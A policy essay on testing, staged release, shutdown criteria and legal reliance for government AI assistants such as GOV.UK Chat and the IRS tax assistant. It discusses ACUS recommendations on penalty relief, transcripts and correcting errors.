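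Agencies classify their own systems, and their inspectors sometimes disagree. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a fraud-detection pilot at the Small Business Administration that the inspector general considered high-impact and managers did not. The US health department put only two of its nearly 450 AI uses in that category, FedScoop reports. Chatbots appear in both high- and low-impact programmes across the government, according to GovExec (2026).

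Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if a senior AI official approves them and, where possible, people can choose whether to take part. The exemption is a sensible way to allow learning, but it needs an end date.

Canada relies mostly on guidance. Its general guide to generative AI sets out principles but no pass mark. The Government of Canada checklist for AI help applications tells departments to test for accuracy, share the results with their communications team and keep monitoring. The most useful advice is in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Roadmap to Scale AI Projects in the Public Sector* (2026), which recommends defining "clear performance thresholds that must be met before full deployment". Each project sets its own thresholds, and not every project has to follow every step in the roadmap.

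In the European Union, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain it. Chatbots are among the examples of systems it covers, according to William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*. A chatbot that discloses it is AI meets this duty even if it then gives someone the wrong deadline.

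The EU's high-risk rules require much more, including risk management and human oversight. They cover systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. They probably don't cover an assistant that explains the eligibility rules, but they may cover one that takes a person's details and assesses her claim. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). European standards bodies had published only one of the supporting technical standards by October 2026, so an agency that wanted to comply early would have little official guidance on what to test.

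Britain has no comparable statute. The Government Digital Service followed a government approach called "Scan, Pilot, Scale", and DSIT published a transparency record before the app pilot. The record lists the data protection and security assessments and describes how the team tests answers. It also describes GOV.UK Chat as "beating industry standards" for accuracy, but doesn't name the standards or give a score. In June 2026, a month after the official launch, the record still covered only the pilot. The public can learn from such a record that testing took place, but can't use it to judge whether the results justified a launch.

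### Releasing in stages

A limited release lets a team find rare errors while few people can be harmed by them. In the GOV.UK app pilot, people asked 2,670 questions, so an error that affects one question in 1,000 had about a 93% chance of occurring at least once. But the agency reviewed answers to only 1,338 of them, and the chance that those answers included the error was about 74%.

The Government Digital Service then released the tool quietly to see how people used it in real conditions. They asked 15,000 questions, so an error that affects one question in 5,000 had about a 95% chance of occurring at least once, though someone would still have to read the answer to notice it.

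A cautious release could have four stages, with a pass mark for each that the agency sets in advance.

1. Staff test the assistant privately on hidden questions, and no member of the public relies on it.
2. Invited users try it, knowing that it is a trial. Experts read every answer about a deadline, money or eligibility within a day or two.
3. The agency opens it without publicity, and experts grade a random sample each week.
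4. The agency announces it, adding topics only as each one passes.

Moving on because the budget year is ending or a minister wants an announcement would defeat the purpose.

### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the version of the assistant that was tested. M-25-21 calls for reassessment after significant modifications, including changes to a system's structure or the setting in which people use it. A new language model clearly qualifies. An edit to the instructions that looks minor may still alter thousands of answers, so it needs testing too. One of the Government Digital Service's main lessons from GOV.UK Chat is to be willing to abandon changes that don't work.

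The best way to test an update is to put the same questions to the old and new versions and compare their answers one by one. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions rises from 90% to 91%. The new version may have corrected 40 wrong answers and introduced 30 new errors. That difference could easily be due to chance, and if three of the new errors are about appeal deadlines, the update has made the assistant more dangerous. Experts should read every newly wrong answer before the team releases the update.

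When the law changes, the team can concentrate its testing on the affected rules. It needs to know in advance which test questions depend on each figure or date, and run them before and after the new rule takes effect. A new tax threshold on 6 April might require rerunning 60 questions, including some about the previous tax year, whose answers should stay the same.

### When to switch it off

M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply with the memo's minimum practices, and to plan for stopping one that performs badly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends emergency plans, staff trained to respond to harmful events, and a secure way to shut a system down. Neither specifies a maximum acceptable number of errors.

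An agency could write its own conditions before launch.

| What happens | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm a critical error that the assistant repeats | Switches off that topic the same day |
| Staff find that a source page misstates the law | Switches off answers from that page until it is correct |
| The monthly sample contains too many critical errors | Switches off the whole assistant |
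| The model changes without a new test | Returns to the tested version, or switches off |
| Nobody is available to review answers | Switches off until someone is |

The number of errors that triggers a shutdown should allow for chance. If the ceiling for critical errors is 0.1% and the agency checks a random sample of 1,000 answers a month, an assistant exactly at the ceiling would average one critical error per sample. The sample would contain four or more in only about 2% of months, so four is a reasonable trigger for closing the whole service. The agency should still correct each error when it finds it.

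The sample has to include answers that nobody complained about and that the monitoring software did not flag. When the assistant is off, its page should give the phone number and links to the guidance, because some visitors will have a deadline that week.

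## Should an authority be bound by its assistant's answers, and what does it owe people after an error?

An authority should cancel penalties for people who reasonably followed its assistant's wrong answer, and accept a late form or appeal wherever the law allows. It should not have to grant a tax break or benefit that the law denies. To claim any protection, people need proof of what the assistant told them, but GOV.UK Chat's records can disappear before a tax return is due.

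### Blank and Osofsky's two rules

Blank and Osofsky divide automated guidance into two kinds. Unilateral guidance gives every user the same statement, such as Emma's answer about travel. Bilateral guidance depends on what the user enters, as in the Interactive Tax Assistant. Blank and Osofsky propose a rule on binding answers and a rule on penalties.

- A unilateral statement should bind the agency if a user reasonably relied on it and it does not conflict with formal law, meaning statutes, regulations and court decisions.
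- Reasonable reliance on either kind of guidance should protect the user from penalties.

The condition about formal law makes the first rule much narrower than it sounds. The rule would not help the woman who missed her housing benefit appeal, because an answer of 60 days contradicts a regulation that sets a limit of 30. The rule matters when the law is unsettled or the agency has discretion.

Cauble describes a man, Oliver, who has breathing difficulties after a stroke. On his doctor's advice, he leaves his city while wildfire smoke makes the air hazardous, but he has no medical appointments where he stays. Case law doesn't settle whether he can deduct the cost of the trip. If an official tool told everyone that such trips were deductible, the first rule would stop the IRS from arguing the opposite against Oliver. But the existing IRS publication suggests that his trip isn't deductible,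 and holding the IRS to that answer wouldn't help him.

Blank and Osofsky leave bilateral answers out of the first rule for three reasons. The accuracy of such an answer depends on the facts the user enters, the answer varies from user to user, and people could abuse it. For example, someone could enter the price of some equipment, ignore the requirement that the equipment be for a business, and get an answer that it is deductible.

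Cauble doubts that the Interactive Tax Assistant belongs in the second group. Its users choose from fixed options, so the IRS can work out every combination of choices and its answer in advance. Cauble calls this "unilateral guidance in disguise" and argues that it is more reasonable for people to rely on an answer when it looks tailored to them.

An agency can't predict what a generative AI assistant will answer, so the first rule, taken literally, would hardly ever apply to GOV.UK Chat or AI Answers. An agency could come close to that rule by honouring the official page that the assistant quotes, since that page is the same for everyone. The penalty rule would cover both tools without changes.

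### What the Administrative Conference adopted

ACUS, which had commissioned Blank and Osofsky's research, adopted Recommendation 2022-3 in June 2022. Three of its 20 paragraphs deal with reliance. Under ACUS's final text, agencies should do the following:

- let users obtain a written record of the conversation, with the date and time
- consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defence against "a penalty or other consequences", and announce their position prominently
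- tell users, including in the written record, if the agency claims the right to depart from the tool's answer.

An agency could follow all three and still offer no protection, because it only has to *consider* a penalty defence. According to UNC School of Law, Blank and Osofsky had recommended that agencies be bound by their assistants' answers at least enough to protect users from penalties, but ACUS did not adopt that recommendation.

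The first committee draft, which ACUS circulated on 5 April 2022, left out the proposed binding rule and contained only the instruction to consider a penalty defence. Three weeks later, ACUS added the words "or other consequences". ACUS's *77th Plenary Session* (2022), the papers for the final vote, includes members' comments on the draft but doesn't appear to give a reason for omitting the rule.

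The official notice of the recommendation says that one aim was to help agencies ensure that people understand the guidance's limitations and "do not rely on it to their detriment" (ACUS, 2022). ACUS seems to have treated reliance mainly as something that clear warnings should prevent. The experiments on warnings described earlier suggest that some people will rely on the answers anyway.

### Why the authority should bear some of the cost

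An agency saves money when people ask a chatbot instead of phoning, but the people who get wrong answers bear the losses. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a year and each saves $5 of staff time, for a total of $5 million. If 0.1% of the answers contain a critical error and one in five of the people who get those answers acts on them, 200 people lose money. If they lose an average of $2,000 each, their losses total $400,000.

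Suppose a team of experts could halve the errors for $100,000 a year. An agency that pays nothing for mistakes would only lose money by hiring the team. If the agency had to compensate people for errors, it would pay out $200,000 less each year with the team in place.

Blank and Osofsky likewise expect that officials would take more care over a tool's answers if those answers bound the agency. That is plausible, but they offer no measurements. Agencies also don't respond to costs quite as companies do. If the money owed after an error came from a central fund, the officials who run the assistant might barely notice it, so it should come from the agency's own budget.

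Fairness is another reason. Most users of an official assistant, unlike people who can afford a lawyer, can't pay for a written opinion that helps them avoid some tax penalties. They also can't find the statutes, regulations and court decisions that support a common penalty defence called "reasonable basis", which informal guidance can't support.

Some of them also face more audits. Cauble reports that for the 2017 tax year the IRS audited 1% of returns claiming the earned income tax credit, compared with 0.3% of other returns. A low-paid worker who claims the credit and follows an answer that is too generous is therefore more likely than most taxpayers to have to pay for the error.

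### Objections to binding answers

Officials can't change a statute by mistake. If every wrong answer bound the agency, a programmer's error could let some taxpayers pay less than Congress requires of everyone else. Cauble thinks allowing this is "likely untenable", but also finds it unsatisfying to leave honest people without a remedy. Blank and Osofsky would not bind the agency to statements that conflict with formal law, which leaves the clearest errors uncovered.

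Governments also need legal authority to spend public money, which is why Charles Richmond lost his pension case. This objection is weaker against penalty relief, because tax statutes already allow some penalties to be cancelled. It is also weaker against late appeals, because if the appeals office hears the woman's case and finds that she qualified for housing benefit all along, it pays only what the law already entitled her to. Where a statute makes a deadline absolute, the legislature would have to create an exception, as Congress did in 1989 for people whom officials had misinformed about Social Security.

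A user might also steer a chatbot into a favourable answer. If a generative assistant gives a wrong but favourable answer 5% of the time, someone who asks 20 times, each in a new chat, has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting that answer at least once. She could save that answer and delete the others.

Blank and Osofsky reply that their penalty rule protects only reasonable reliance, so an agency or court could reject the claim of someone who entered false facts. Some tax defences also require people to disclose the source they relied on, which should discourage abuse.

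Cauble points out that it can be hard to tell an honest mistake from a dishonest claim. An aspiring model who buys artificial teeth to improve her appearance might sincerely believe the IRS tool's answer that they are deductible. Or she might suspect that the answer is meant for people with a medical need and claim the deduction anyway.

The IRS partly solves this problem with letter rulings, which are formal replies about a particular taxpayer's transaction. The taxpayer has to describe all the relevant facts, discuss the law and pay a fee, and can then generally rely on the ruling. A taxpayer who leaves out a relevant fact loses that protection, whether by accident or on purpose, so the IRS has less need to investigate motives.

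An assistant could borrow part of this by listing the facts its answer relies on, such as "You need the teeth for a medical reason." The user would lose protection if she knew a listed fact was false, but she shouldn't lose it for omitting a fact the assistant never asked about.

The last objection is that agencies might withdraw useful tools. In *Comment from Special Council Jeffrey Lubbers on Automated Legal Guidance*, Lubbers (2022) worried that even having to provide transcripts "might discourage agencies from using these tools", and noted that the research gave no example of an agency that provided them. Lubbers wanted ACUS to add "When feasible", but the adopted text doesn't include those words. UNC School of Law reports that some agencies have since improved their record-keeping. That is only weak evidence against the objection, because a transcript costs an agency far less than liability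 would.

Letter rulings are a better test, because they bind the IRS and it still issues them. But getting one requires writing a legal argument and paying a fee, which few people would do to ask about a dental bill. If every chatbot answer bound the IRS, the agency might make the chatbot nearly as hard to use.

Withdrawing a tool from some topics might do little harm. One person in Cauble's survey read the Interactive Tax Assistant's disclaimer and asked, "If they're not responsible for the advice they provide what's the point?" Cauble answers that people may still reach the right conclusion more often with the guidance than without it, but is less sure about questions that depend on detailed facts, which may not suit automated guidance at all. If liability made an agency drop those questions and keep the simple ones, most users would still have a useful tool.

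### Cancelling the penalty but not the tax

Suppose an official assistant wrongly tells a homeowner that her new $12,000 heating system qualifies for a $3,000 tax credit. She claims it, and two years later the tax office audits her. She owes the $3,000, plus $420 in simple interest at 7% a year, and the office could add a 20% penalty of $600.

| Policy | She pays after the audit | Compared with a neighbour who got the right answer |
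|---|---|---|
| No relief | $4,020 | Pays $1,020 more |
| Cancel the penalty | $3,420 | Pays $420 more |
| Cancel the penalty and the interest | $3,000 | Pays the same |
| Bind the authority to its answer | $0 | Pays $3,000 less |

Binding the authority to its assistant's wrong answer would give the person it misinformed $3,000 that her neighbour can't have. Cancelling the penalty means the government doesn't punish her for following its own advice. Interest is harder to decide, because she had the use of the $3,000 for two years. A fair rule would charge interest until the authority discovers its mistake, then pause it until the authority tells her.

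The table assumes that she would have bought the heating system anyway. If the credit persuaded her to buy it, she may have lost more. She was willing to pay $9,000 after the credit but not the full $12,000, so the system is worth between those amounts to her, and she has lost up to $3,000 that penalty relief won't make up for.

The case for binding the agency to its answer is therefore stronger when someone asks before spending the money. Similarly, the IRS can revoke a letter ruling retroactively if the taxpayer had already completed the transaction when she requested it, though the ruling may still protect her from penalties. But Cauble points out that even someone who asks only when filing a return can suffer if she then makes commitments she can't easily undo and later gets an unexpected tax bill. The authority could at least let her pay in instalments.

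Penalty relief also gives people little reason to steer the chatbot toward a false answer. If the tax office audits 1% of returns, escaping a $600 penalty is worth about $6 on average. An answer that bound the authority would be worth the full $3,000.

ACUS has recommended something similar for written replies to people who ask an agency how the law applies to them. Under Recommendation 2024-2 (*Adoption of Recommendations*, 2024), agencies should, where lawful and appropriate, reduce the hardship of people who followed such a reply, even if they had no right to rely on it. An agency might waive the penalty or enforce the correct rule only from then on.

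The same recommendation lists factors for deciding when to let people rely on a reply, including how complete the person's facts were, how certain the law was, and whether she would otherwise suffer significant hardship. These would work for a chatbot too. Another factor, the formality of the process and the authority of the officials who wrote the reply, would count against a generative assistant because no official writes its answers. I would give that factor little weight when only a penalty is at stake, since the agency chose to publish answers that no official had read.

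Penalty relief doesn't help a man who never claims a benefit because a chatbot wrongly told him he didn't qualify, since he has no penalty to cancel. He needs the agency to accept his claim late and, if the law permits, to backdate it. The woman with the housing benefit letter needs a hearing. ACUS's phrase "other consequences" could cover a missed deadline, but an agency still has to decide to apply it that way.

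### What the record should contain

To claim relief two years later, the homeowner would have to show what she asked and what the assistant answered. A transcript would show both, along with whether she gave the relevant facts. The date shows which law applied, and a list of the pages the assistant showed her helps settle whether she could have caught the error. Those pages may have changed since, so the record should keep their text as it was when she saw it.

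It should also identify the version of the system. Staff could then put her question to the same version several times to see whether other people probably got the same answer. ACUS recommends only the transcript, with its date and time, and a notice of when the agency last updated the tool. That is enough for a scripted assistant with a good archive, but not for a generative one that answers the same question differently from day to day.

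GOV.UK Chat users can see their history for 90 days. Which? reports that the government also keeps logs for 12 months, for cybersecurity and product development, and stores the data separately from the identities people use to sign in. Suppose a new landlord asks about rental income on 1 May 2026. Her copy disappears at the end of July, and the log expires around 1 May 2027, but her return for that tax year isn't due until 31 January 2028. Unless she has saved the answer, both records will be gone nine months before the deadline.

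The Alaska Court System leaves users of AVA, its chatbot, to keep their own copies of its answers. It suggests taking a screenshot or pasting the answer into a Word document, which anyone could edit. The court has its own transcripts, but it tells people not to enter their names or other personal details. That is good for privacy, but it would make it hard for someone to prove which transcript was hers.

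Blank and Osofsky suggest an agency could ask for a name and date of birth before it supplies a record. But people might hesitate to ask about unpaid tax or their immigration status if they had to identify themselves. The agency could instead let each user download a file with the full conversation, the source text, a chat number and a digital signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The user could keep the file as long as she needed it, and the agency could check that it was genuine without having stored her name.

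### Putting an error right

Suppose staff discover on 10 June that, since 1 May, an assistant has been giving the time limit for appeals as 60 days instead of 30. The agency should take five steps, starting the first two the same day.

1. Find the people who got the wrong answer. Staff should search the logs for every answer about that deadline since 1 May, because a generative assistant may have phrased the same mistake in dozens of ways.
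2. Tell everyone the agency can reach. A man with a letter dated 25 May still has two weeks to appeal, but only if he learns of the mistake in time.
3. Correct the page or the system, and test the answer again before restoring the topic.
4. Publish the wrong answer, the right one, the dates when people may have seen the error, and what they should do now.
5. Cancel penalties and accept late appeals. Anyone with a record of the wrong answer should get this relief without having to argue that it was reasonable to believe a government deadline.

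The second step matters most to people the assistant wrongly told they had no claim. Nobody audits them, so a message from the agency may be their only chance to learn of the error. This step is also the hardest to combine with privacy, as New York's anonymous logs showed.

An app could avoid this problem by showing the correction in the user's saved conversation, without giving staff the user's name. With GOV.UK Chat's 90-day limit, that would work only for recent conversations. To reach everyone else, the agency could put a notice in the chatbot and on the benefit page, include one in new decision letters, and alert the charities and advisers that people turn to when an appeal fails.

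Partial models exist for the fourth step. ACUS recommends a public, searchable archive that identifies and explains updates to a tool, and a way for users to report errors. Blank and Osofsky describe how the IRS, after criticism from taxpayers and practitioners, committed in 2021 to archive certain frequently asked questions. Such an archive helps someone prove what the agency used to tell people, but it doesn't alert anyone who read the old answer. A generative assistant has no fixed list of answers to archive, so a dated notice of each serious error would be more useful.

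Paying for errors could also give an agency a reason not to look for them. If each mistake it finds leads to apologies and cancelled penalties, a manager with a tight budget may choose to check fewer answers each month. Someone outside the team, such as a public auditor, should be able to read the logs and order a correction. A user with a genuine record of a wrong answer should also be able to get relief even if the agency hasn't admitted the error.
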